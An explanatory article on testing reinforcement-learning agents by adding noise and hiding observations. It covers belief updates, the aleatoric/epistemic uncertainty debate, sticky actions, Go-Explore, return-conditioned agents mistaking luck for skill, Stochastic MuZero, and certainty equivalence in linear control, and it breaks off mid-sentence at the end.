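# Testing how agents handle uncertainty by adding noise and hiding observations in control tasks

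## What these tests are and what they try to find out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers mostly train and compare agents in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure walk, or playing an old video game. Most of these simulations are nearly deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation almost always has the same result. In the real world, however, motors slip and cameras lose frames. To find out how an agent copes with chance and missing information, researchers take a standard task, add randomness or withhold observations, and compare agents on the modified version.

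Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one such test to compare two agents that represent uncertainty in different ways. A simulated robot swings a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string, and earns reward while the ball is in the cup. At each step the agent issues motor commands between −1 and 1. Before the simulator executes a command, the experimenters add a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.3, so a command of 0.5 ends up between about −0.1 and 1.1 in 95% of cases. The agent receives only every fourth to eighth camera image. In between, it receives a placeholder and a validity flag, an extra input that identifies the placeholder. It receives the cup's position at every step but can see the ball's position only in the images.

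Between images the ball keeps swinging, and motor noise makes each prediction of its position a little worse than the last. A careful agent would keep track of where the ball probably is and how uncertain that estimate has become, while a careless one might swing the cup until the ball happens to land in it. Tests of this kind are hard to interpret mainly because both agents could get a decent score.

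### States, observations and beliefs

The usual mathematical description of a control task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward of an episode, G = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ ≤ 1 is the discount factor. Later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

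In the cup task the agent never receives the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s), the probability of observation o in state s. The agent then has to infer the state from what it has observed and done so far. If it does this perfectly, the result is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states given the whole history. Badings and colleagues note that a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, so a policy that receives the exact belief doesn't need the raw history. They also note that finding the best policy is undecidable for POMDPs in general, which is one reason practical agents approximate.

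When the agent acts and a new observation arrives, the belief changes by a fixed rule. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of randomised Atari games, write it as

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ O(oₜ₊₁ | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) · bₜ(s)

The sum on the right applies the transition function to the old belief, which gives a prediction. The factor O then weights each candidate state by how likely the new observation is in that state. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. If no image arrives, the agent skips the weighting and uses the prediction alone.

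A toy example illustrates the rule. A cart stands on a straight track with its motor off. A steady wind blows either left or right for the whole episode, with equal probability, and shifts the cart 1 unit per step in that direction. At each step, a jolt may also move the cart 2 units, to the left with probability 0.1 or to the right with probability 0.1. The camera shows the cart's exact position, but nothing measures the wind. Suppose the cart moves 1 unit to the right. If the wind blows right, this happens when there is no jolt, which has probability 0.8. If the wind blows left, it happens only when there is a jolt to the right, which has probability 0.1. The belief that the wind blows right therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. A second move of 1 unit to the right raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01), or about 0.98.

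### How a hidden state comes to look like randomness

To an agent that receives only the current image, the cart simply jumps about. Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance of the next state, given an observation o and an action a, into two terms:

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a])

The outer expectation and outer variance are taken over the states compatible with the observation, weighted by the agent's belief. The first term measures how much the outcome would vary even if the agent knew the state. The second measures how much the average outcome differs between the candidate states.

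For the cart's next position, the jolts give the first term, 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. The wind gives the second. It moves the average outcome to +1 or −1 with equal probability, which adds a variance of 1 and brings the total to 1.8. For an agent without memory, the cart moves by −3, −1, +1 or +3 units in 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of cases. The agent cannot tell from these frequencies that a constant wind causes more than half of the variance, and further training would only make its estimates of the frequencies more precise.

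Memory changes this. The table follows an agent that updates its belief after each move of +1.

| Moves of +1 so far | Belief that the wind blows right | Jolt term | Wind term | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

The jolt term stays the same because past jolts don't help predict the next one. The wind term almost vanishes within two steps, and a wind gauge would remove it immediately.

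### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data the agent has, because outcomes are random or the state is hidden. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or experience and shrinks with more of it. Badings and colleagues illustrate both with a car. The same push on the accelerator does not produce exactly the same speed each time, and this variation is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty about its mass is epistemic, and better measurements reduce it. In the cart example, an agent at the start of training has epistemic uncertainty about how often jolts occur, which a few thousand steps of experience remove.

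The uncertainty from the hidden wind is harder to classify. For an agent without memory, it can be counted as aleatoric because more training data doesn't reduce it. Becker and Neumann classify it this way, tracing aleatoric uncertainty to "partial observability or inherent stochasticity of the system". Barsainyan and colleagues reserve "true aleatoric uncertainty" for the first term of the formula and call the second "aliasing-induced", where aliasing means that different states produce the same observation. Most of the second term disappears if the agent has memory, even though the simulator is the same. So how much uncertainty is aleatoric depends on which sensors the agent has and how far back it can remember. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, similarly notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

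If a simulator draws a new mass for the car at the start of every episode, the mass also changes from a gap in the engineers' knowledge to a hidden state. However long the agent trains, it can't know the current mass in advance, so it must infer it from how the car responds.

### The dispute over the two labels

Cases like these have led some researchers to doubt the two-way division itself. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an essay from ICLR Blogposts, collects definitions that contradict one another and takes up the view of the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that modellers use the labels only to say which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Its main example is a chatbot whose uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible given the text so far, but reducible if it asks a follow-up question. A robot's uncertainty may likewise be irreducible given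 the camera images it has, but reducible once the next one arrives.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves by example that more training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty as the field usually measures it. All training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The agent has to predict a label in region 1, where every label equals one hidden bit, set once by a fair coin flip. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the prediction target, that is, how much knowing one would reveal about the other. Here it equals one full bit, and the aleatoric part is zero. No amount of data from region 0 reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from region 1 removes it. Young therefore proposes to separate epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from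 epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The distinction matters for control tests because an agent that trains in a calm simulator learns nothing about how strong the noise will be in the test, however long it trains.

A different objection is that the two words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for four or more different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's uncertainty about its prediction, the amount by which more data would reduce that uncertainty, the accuracy of the prediction, and the scatter in the data. The paper proposes starting from the decision at hand and defining uncertainty as the loss that the agent expects, under its own beliefs, from its best available action. This quantity is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is logarithmic.

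There is also evidence that common methods fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A post in ICLR Blogposts cites a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of five networks on one set of photographs and tested it on a mixture containing 20 per cent foreign images. Disagreement between the networks, which serves as the epistemic estimate, should rise on foreign images, but it did not do so systematically. The paper also shows that disagreement can add at most log M to the measured uncertainty when the ensemble has M members, so large departures from the training data may look no worse than moderate ones. Aldomà and colleagues want a third category, domain uncertainty, for whether an input resembles the training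 data.

Some researchers defend the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports a reply by Sale and colleagues (2026), who argue that the split was always relative to a stated modelling set-up. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, holding that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data, more computation or a richer class of models, and that the two terms are usable once that resource is named. Aldomà and colleagues themselves grant that the standard division "remains conceptually useful". The two estimates can also be distinct in practice. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate correlated with the model's errors, while the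 aleatoric estimate correlated with disagreement among human annotators (0.78).

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, since both accept that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean little until someone has specified what may change. This is comparatively easy in simulated control, because the experimenters write the noise and choose the agent's sensors. They can fix the sensors and the length of the agent's memory, and allow only further episodes of the same modified task. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the uncertainty that would remain after those episodes. The experimental findings raise a separate, more practical concern. They come mostly from classifiers, but they give good reason not to take an agent's reported "epistemic uncertainty" at face value.

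### World models, filtering and smoothing

Many of the agents in these tests contain a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. When observations are incomplete, the model has to infer a belief-like internal state from the history. The agent can use the model to plan, or to train a policy on imagined sequences of events.

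An agent can estimate a state from observations by filtering or smoothing. Filtering uses the observations up to the moment being estimated, and smoothing also uses later ones. Suppose the ball in the cup task disappears from view for six steps and then reappears on the left. Smoothing uses the new image to revise the estimates for all six steps, while filtering leaves them unchanged. During an episode, an agent can only filter when it estimates the present state, because the later images do not exist yet. It can smooth during training, when it learns from recorded episodes.

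The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) is the world model used by two well-known families of agents, PlaNet and Dreamer. PlaNet searches for good action sequences inside the model, while Dreamer trains a policy on imagined ones. The RSSM carries information forward in a deterministic memory and a random internal state. At each step it predicts a distribution for the random state, then corrects it using the new image. Even in training, where the recordings include later images, the RSSM filters rather than smooths, inferring each state from only the previous state, the last action and the current image.

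### Why the standard tasks contain so little chance

Becker and Neumann point out that the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics tasks that includes the cup task, has deterministic simulation and rendering. A physics engine computes the next positions and velocities from the current ones by fixed arithmetic. Barsainyan and colleagues describe Atari games, the other standard suite, as deterministic or nearly so. An emulator runs the program of an old games console, and the same inputs lead to the same screens. Starting positions may differ between episodes, but little or nothing after that is random.

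In the variance formula, the first term is close to zero for these tasks. The second may not be, because a still image does not show how fast anything is moving. But a few consecutive frames mostly supply that information, and many Atari set-ups combine four of them for this purpose. A model that predicts a single outcome with no spread therefore loses very little in these tasks, so a high score is not enough to distinguish it from a model with well-founded probabilities.

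*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced a suite of 31 tasks, 15 of them partially observable. These 15 are modified versions of five basic tasks, such as cart-pole balancing and the swing-up of a two-link pendulum, each changed in three ways. One version removes velocities from the observations and leaves only positions and angles. Another adds Gaussian noise to the observations and delays the effect of actions. The third varies the physical parameters from episode to episode, so the agent has to infer them from its observations and actions, as with the mass of the car above. The paper cites forerunners of these modifications going back to the 1990s. For Atari games, researchers tried random starts, random frame skips and sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. Later suites are broader. Robust-Gymnasium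 (2025) can disturb observations, actions or the environment itself across sixty tasks. STORI sorts disturbances into five types, including rules that drift over time. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) distinguishes eight categories of partial observability and selects tasks in which memory has been shown to raise the score. This selection addresses a weakness of the earlier suites, in which the agent might not have needed the hidden information.

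### Three claims that a good result might support

When an agent does well in a modified task, saying that it "handles uncertainty" can mean that it scores well under noise, that its beliefs are accurate, or that it acts differently because it is uncertain. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A good score does not show that an agent has a belief about what it cannot see. In the cart example with the motor switched on, the agent can move the cart any distance at each step and tries to keep it near the centre. An agent without memory can cancel the displacement it sees in the current image, but the wind and the jolts then move the cart again, so its average squared distance from the centre is 1.8. An agent that knew the wind would also cancel the wind's effect and reach 0.8. If the pass mark is 2, both agents pass, even though the first has no belief about the wind.

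Agents in published tests also find ways around the problem. Barsainyan and colleagues covered part of the right side of the screen in the game Boxing, and the agents learned to keep their opponents in the part that remained visible. A good score is weak evidence that an agent can track an opponent it cannot see, because it seldom has to. We also can't tell from the score whether the agents did this out of something like caution or simply because it earned points in training.

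Testing whether an agent's beliefs are accurate requires comparing its model's predictions with the simulator's true state. The agent's score is a poor substitute for this comparison. Conversely, Becker and Neumann report, in line with earlier work, that a model's predictive performance is often uninformative about the quality of the agent built on it. A policy can ignore an accurate belief, or the task may not reward anything that the belief could improve.

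Showing that uncertainty changes what the agent does is the hardest of the three. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a small task that comes close. In each episode, the agent has to guess a hidden label, −1 or +1, from noisy readings, and can choose when to stop collecting evidence and guess. The noise level is also hidden and varies between episodes from 0.3 to 1.2, so a sensible agent should adjust its stopping to the noise. A policy with explicit running statistics of its uncertainty adapted its stopping more smoothly as the noise rose, and earned slightly more in the noisiest episodes. But a simpler model without those statistics had the best return overall, so comparing average scores alone would have missed the difference in behaviour.

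Even the adapted stopping could come from a policy that has learned to respond to fluctuating readings without estimating how likely its guess is to be right. A stricter experiment would hold the agent's best guess fixed, vary only how much the evidence supports it, and check whether the action changes.

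## Failures that added randomness can expose

Noise usually lowers scores, but a lower score alone does not show what went wrong, so a tester should decide in advance which failure to provoke. Two failures have clear mechanisms and have appeared in published agents: an agent may have memorised a sequence of actions that works only if nothing unexpected happens, or it may have learned from lucky episodes as if they resulted from skill. Other failures need different tests. For instance, an agent may form poor beliefs when data are missing, and a recurrent state-space model (RSSM) may learn to expect more randomness than the task contains.

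### Memorised action sequences

Atari games contain almost no randomness, and early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers commonly use to run them, always started a given game in the same state. An agent could therefore reach a high score by finding one good sequence of joystick inputs and repeating it while ignoring the screen. This is called an open-loop policy, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what it observes.

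*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that deliberately exploits determinism. It stores everything it has tried in a tree, where each node is the complete sequence of actions and observations since the start of the game. After an episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and records at each node the highest total score that any continuation has achieved so far. In the next episode it follows the best path it knows, apart from rare random actions, which become rarer at nodes it has visited often. Because the game is deterministic, the algorithm needs to try an action only once at a node to learn what it does there.

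The Brute cannot detect that two screens are similar, so nothing it learns in one situation carries over to another. Even so, after 50 million frames it beat two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ), in two of five games. DQN is a neural network that uses the last four frames to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Sarsa(λ) makes the same kind of estimate from hand-designed image features. Machado and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, under a different protocol, in which the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

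Memorisation can also be one part of an agent that otherwise learns normally. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, recalls an agent for Ms. Pac-Man that saved its actions whenever it completed a level and replayed them when it next met that level. It scored about 1 million points with this trick and about 25,000 without it.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a form of action noise called sticky actions. At every frame, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability ς and executes the previous one again. They recommend ς = 0.25. If the agent keeps requesting the new action, it takes effect immediately in 75 per cent of cases, one frame late in 19 per cent, and later than that in 6 per cent. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. (The probability of a delay of k frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς). The paper prints this formula with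 ς and 1 − ς exchanged.)

A player who watches the screen will hardly notice such delays, but they ruin a memorised sequence. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. A delay can also take the Brute to a screen that is not yet in its tree, where it has no record of what to do next.

The noise had to meet three requirements. The executed action should depend only on the agent's current choice and the previous executed action. The noise should not make games harder for algorithms that do not rely on determinism, and it should be easy to add without changing the emulator.

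The common alternatives to sticky actions have drawbacks. Many researchers made the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, usually up to 30, at the start of a game. These "no-ops" vary the starting point, but the game is deterministic from then on, and methods like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, no-ops have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds randomness throughout the game, but it can be too destructive. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send it over the edge. Sticky actions only repeat something the agent chose, so an agent that anticipates the edge can switch to doing nothing and will probably stop in time.

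The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

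The Brute lost between 62 and 100 per cent of its score, while DQN never lost more than 11 per cent. Sarsa(λ) lost 18 per cent in Asterix and 19 per cent in Space Invaders, which is too much to put down to chance, given 24 runs in each condition. These scores are consistent with two explanations: Sarsa(λ) may have been exploiting determinism a little, or the noise may have made these games harder for it, contrary to the second requirement.

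Sticky actions were on during training as well as testing, so these results show that the Brute cannot learn in a noisy game. They do not show whether a sequence learned in a deterministic game breaks down under noise. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that tests this, using two versions of one agent on 61 games. The version that had memorised sequences did significantly worse under several mild forms of noise, one of them equivalent to sticky actions. The version trained with random perturbations did worse in the deterministic games but was more robust to noise.

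Continuing to score well when sticky actions are added is evidence only that an agent reacts to the screen. DQN passes this test with no model of the game's randomness and no memory beyond four frames.

### Whether stickiness changes the ranking of agents

If sticky actions lowered all scores in proportion, researchers could ignore them when ranking agents. In *Dopamine*, a paper introducing a software framework for such experiments, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved successor, with and without sticky actions. Scores typically fell with stickiness, though Rainbow's seemed to rise in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN in both conditions.

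In the same paper, Castro and colleagues also compared four agents of the DQN family in Seaquest, first with the settings from each agent's original publication and then with one common set. C51 led by a large margin with the original settings, but IQN led with the common settings, which include sticky actions. The common settings also changed when an episode ends and how often some of the agents explore at random, so the new order may have nothing to do with stickiness. Finding out would require a run that changes only stickiness.

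Neither DQN nor Rainbow memorises whole games, so there was little reason for sticky actions to reverse their ranking. Stickiness can matter much more for other kinds of agent. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, an agent that seeks out events its model predicts badly, in the game Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions and no reward from the game, its exploration stalled immediately. Random delays remain unpredictable however long the agent trains, so it can keep seeking them out indefinitely. A modified version that accounts for unpredictable events explored most of the rooms.

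### The dispute over Go-Explore

The best-known argument about determinism in testing also concerns Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to collect keys and avoid traps through a long series of rooms, and rewards are so rare that random play almost never finds one. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, November 2018) announced scores far above the previous best average of 11,347.

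Go-Explore works in two phases. In the first, it keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, picks one, returns to it by loading a saved emulator state, and tries random actions from there. If it reaches a new situation, or a known one with a higher score, it saves the path. This phase produces fixed sequences of actions, which Lehman and colleagues themselves call brittle. In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best sequences in a game with random no-ops at the start, so that it can cope with small deviations.

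Irpan raised two objections within a day or so. The first was that the agent holding the previous record had faced sticky actions, while Go-Explore had faced only no-ops. Lehman and colleagues responded in December with new tests. The results for two versions of Go-Explore appear below. One version identifies situations from a shrunken image of the screen, and the other also uses game-specific knowledge, such as the character's position and how many keys it holds.

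| Randomness | Average score from images only | Average score with game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No-ops only | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Sticky actions in the test only | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Sticky actions in the imitation phase and the test | 33,836 | 281,264 |

The middle row shows how much the networks still depended on undisturbed play. The version with game knowledge lost 85 per cent of its score when it was first tested with sticky actions. Training with them recovered much of the loss. Every figure in the table is above the old record, which answers the objection about unequal test conditions.

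Irpan's other objection, which he considered more important, was about training. Go-Explore's search phase needs a game that is deterministic or can be reset to any saved state, and the rival agents had no such help. One of them, in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), learned with sticky actions throughout and averaged 11,618. Lehman and colleagues replied that most practical training takes place in simulators, which can be made deterministic, and that users care only whether the finished policy is robust. They suggested separate benchmarks for agents that must handle randomness only when tested and for agents that must also learn under it, but conceded that they had not tested Go-Explore on the second kind. Separate benchmarks seem right, because they measure different abilities that the original announcement had mixed up. *First return, then explore* (2020),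 the later paper on the method, evaluates every score with no-ops and sticky actions combined.

Irpan also doubted that one can always find a solution first and make it robust afterwards. He imagined an archer with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and one with a wide bullseye worth 50. In still air, a perfect archer should aim at the tiny one. If the archer hits the tiny bullseye 10 per cent of the time in gusty wind and the wide one 70 per cent, the average scores per shot are 10 and 35, so the wide target is the better choice. Practising on the tiny target in the wind would improve the archer's aim slightly, but the wide target would still be the better choice.

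### Luck taken for skill

The archer's plan goes wrong because the search that produced it didn't include wind. An agent trained on many windy shots can also choose the wrong target if it learns only from the shots that scored well.

Some agents learn in roughly this way. The best known is Decision Transformer, a neural network trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the return that the episode went on to achieve. An operator then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the actions the network predicts. This is sensible in a deterministic task, since actions that earned a high return once will earn it again. If chance plays a part, the high return may have been luck, and the same actions may not earn it again.

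For example, an agent might have two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 3. The recordings contain 1,000 episodes, 500 with each action.

| Return | Episodes with the safe action | Episodes with the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 150 |
| 5 | 500 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 350 |

All 150 episodes with a return of 10 used the risky action. An agent that imitates them will take that action every time and average 3, when it could have had 5. More data would not help, because about 150,000 of a million episodes would return 10, and all of them would still have used the risky action. If the risky action always returned 10, the same agent would be right to choose it, so a deterministic benchmark cannot reveal the fault.

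The general rule is

P(a | R) ∝ P(R | a) · π(a)

where P(a | R) is the share of action a among episodes with return R, and π(a) is how often the recordings contain that action. What counts is the chance that an action produces the return R. What it pays the rest of the time does not enter the formula.

In this example the operator could avoid the mistake by asking for 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gamble in which no request gives a good result. One action always returns 1. A second returns 1 half of the time, but loses so much the other half that it averages −2.5. A third has an even worse average. If all three are equally common in the recordings, two thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 used the first action and one third used the second. An agent asked for 1 copies these proportions and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

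Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, an agent trained by this kind of imitation reliably achieves the requested result if and only if knowing the result would not change how likely each of the environment's responses to the agent's actions is. The two-action gamble fails this condition because the risky action wins with probability 0.3 overall but won every time in the episodes that returned 10.

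Their remedy, ESPER, labels each episode with the average return of a group of similar episodes instead of its own return. One neural network sorts the episodes into groups, and training penalises this network whenever its grouping helps a second network predict what the environment does next. The grouping can then reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was. In the two-action gamble, the groups would be the safe and the risky episodes, with averages of 5 and 3, so a request for 5 would produce the safe action.

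They compared three agents on their gamble, on Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after each move. The third agent, CQL, estimates the average future reward of each action and is designed to keep those estimates low. The best possible average is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
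|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful. The paper's results table gives 0.80, but the text gives the agent's maximum as 0.2, equivalent to winning 60 per cent of games. The difference matters because 0.80 is better than CQL's score and 0.2 is much worse. The results on the other two tasks support the argument and don't have this discrepancy. Training the return-conditioned agent on twenty times as much data also didn't improve it, as the theory predicts.

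Paster and colleagues observed the same problem with a simpler network, so the transformer design is not the cause. The problem should also affect any planner that generates whole episodes to match a high requested return. Some diffusion planners do this by refining random noise step by step into a sequence of states and actions, so they would generate the lucky outcomes along with the actions.

### Planning with a single predicted outcome

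Agents that plan with a world model can also mistake luck for skill if the model predicts only one outcome for each action. MuZero, an agent for board games and Atari, uses such a model to search a tree of possible action sequences. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how this search can go wrong.

A driver, for example, can stay at home for a reward of 6 or go out. The road is dry or icy with equal probability, and the driver sees which before choosing a speed. Driving fast gives a reward of 10 on a dry road and −20 on an icy one, while driving slowly gives 0. A driver who goes fast only on dry roads gets an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from going out, so staying at home is better. But a model trained on this driver's trips to predict reward from the actions alone will predict 10 for "go out, then drive fast", because the driver went fast only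 when the road happened to be dry. A search over action sequences with this model will therefore recommend going out.

The paper nonetheless reports that MuZero did "surprisingly well" in its random tasks. Before any speed is chosen, the model's value for going out is correctly 5, because that value averages over both kinds of road. The search also tends to avoid a misleading branch if the agent's learned policy gives a low probability to the action that leads there. So a decent score in a random task does not show that an agent's model represents chance.

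*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero to address this problem. Its model first predicts an afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted but before chance has intervened. In backgammon, this is the board after a move and before the next roll of the dice. The model then predicts a set of chance outcomes, their probabilities, and the next state for each. During the search, the agent chooses actions at decision nodes and draws random outcomes at chance nodes. In the driving example, it would draw dry and icy roads equally often, choose a speed for each, and arrive at the correct value of 5.

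Schrittwieser's post about the work (2022) reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero in the full game of 2048. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts Stochastic MuZero's average score at about 510,000 points. HyperAI's *2048 On 2048*, a leaderboard that credits its figures to the original paper, lists a rounded 300,000 for MuZero and 500,000 for AlphaZero, a related agent that plans with the game's real simulator. Having to learn its model of chance therefore seems to have lowered Stochastic MuZero's score little, if at all. In Go, which has no randomness, Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero, which suggests that its advantage in 2048 comes from modelling chance and not from being a generally stronger agent.

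Schrittwieser also says that the model learned to predict a single outcome in Go and 21 outcomes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice, although nobody had programmed the dice into it. This is more direct evidence that the model represents the game's randomness than any score would be. The evidence would be stronger with the model's predicted probabilities, which should be 1/36 for each double and 1/18 for every other roll.

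Related work supports this. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021), an agent that treated its opponent's moves as chance events beat a version of MuZero trained on recorded games at chess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, still describes standard MuZero as strongest in deterministic or nearly deterministic settings.

### Matching the noise to the failure

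Noise meant to catch memorised sequences should be mild and last for the whole episode. It only has to prevent exact repetition and need not change which action is best. Sticky actions work well for this, whereas random starting positions still let an agent replay a memorised sequence for the rest of the episode. Adding the noise at test time is enough, as shown when Go-Explore networks trained without sticky actions were tested with them.

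Added noise can expose an agent that mistakes lucky outcomes for good actions only if it affects some actions more than others. Suppose action A returns 5 on average and action B returns 3, with equal numbers of recorded episodes for each, and the agent imitates episodes that return more than 8. If both returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, practically all of the imitated episodes used A, so the agent chooses the better action despite the noise. If B's standard deviation is 4 instead, B exceeds 8 in 10.6 per cent of its episodes and A in only 0.1 per cent. About 99 per cent of the imitated episodes then used B, the worse action.

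A tester can create this imbalance without altering the rewards. Action noise causes more failures on a narrow ledge than on a broad path, just as the same gusts make the archer miss the tiny bullseye far more often than the wide one. But the noise must be present when the agent collects its training data. An agent trained without noise has no lucky episodes to learn from, so if it fails in a noisy test, the cause is something else.

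## Choosing tasks in which uncertainty changes the best action

Noise can lower every agent's score without changing what any of them should do. An agent that models such noise perfectly then chooses the same actions as one that ignores it, so no number of test episodes will distinguish them. This happens exactly in one well-known family of control tasks, and a worked example shows what a tester has to change.

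### A task in which the noise makes no difference

A motorised cart stands x units from its target. At each step the agent sees x and issues a command u, and the cart moves to

x′ = x + u + w

where w is a random number with mean 0 and variance σ². Adding a random number to the motor command, as in the cup task, has this effect. Each step costs x² + u², so the agent pays for being far from the target and for pushing hard. Its task is to keep the average cost as low as possible over a long episode.

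Suppose that the cost still to come from position x is Px², plus a part that does not depend on x. After the command u, the expected future cost is

E[P(x + u + w)²] = P(x + u)² + 2P(x + u)·E[w] + Pσ²

The middle term is zero because w averages zero. The last term is the same for every command, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent therefore minimises u² + P(x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives u = −P/(1 + P)·x. With this command, the cost from x onwards is x² + P/(1 + P)·x², which must equal Px². So P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² = 1 + P and gives P = 1.618. The best gain, the fraction of the distance each command should remove, is P/(1 + P) = 0.618.

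This result does not depend on the variance σ². Noise only adds a cost of Pσ² per step, which is 0.146 at σ = 0.3 and 14.6 at σ = 3. No agent can avoid this increase, but a tester who saw it might conclude that the agent copes badly with noise.

Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, because the best policy treats the random quantity as if it were certain to equal its average. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, give the same argument for any number of positions, velocities and motors. The property also holds for any noise distribution with zero mean, as long as the noise is independent across steps.

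Additive noise, like sticky actions, can still show whether an agent reacts to what it sees or replays a memorised sequence. In the Stanford lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, Lall simulated a random linear system with five state variables and two inputs for 30 steps. The best feedback policy had an average cost of 224.2, compared with 423.7 for a fixed sequence of commands planned at the start as if there were no noise, and 442.0 for doing nothing. But the best feedback policy is the same one that a designer would have computed without knowing about the noise.

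Much the same holds if the agent sees x only through a noisy sensor. With Gaussian noise, the best command is −0.618 times the mean of the agent's belief about x, however wide that belief is. The amount of noise matters only in computing that mean, because the agent should give less weight to a poor sensor. Such a task can therefore test how well an agent estimates the state, but not whether it acts differently when it is unsure.

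### Noise that grows with the action

Now suppose that the motor becomes less reliable the harder it works:

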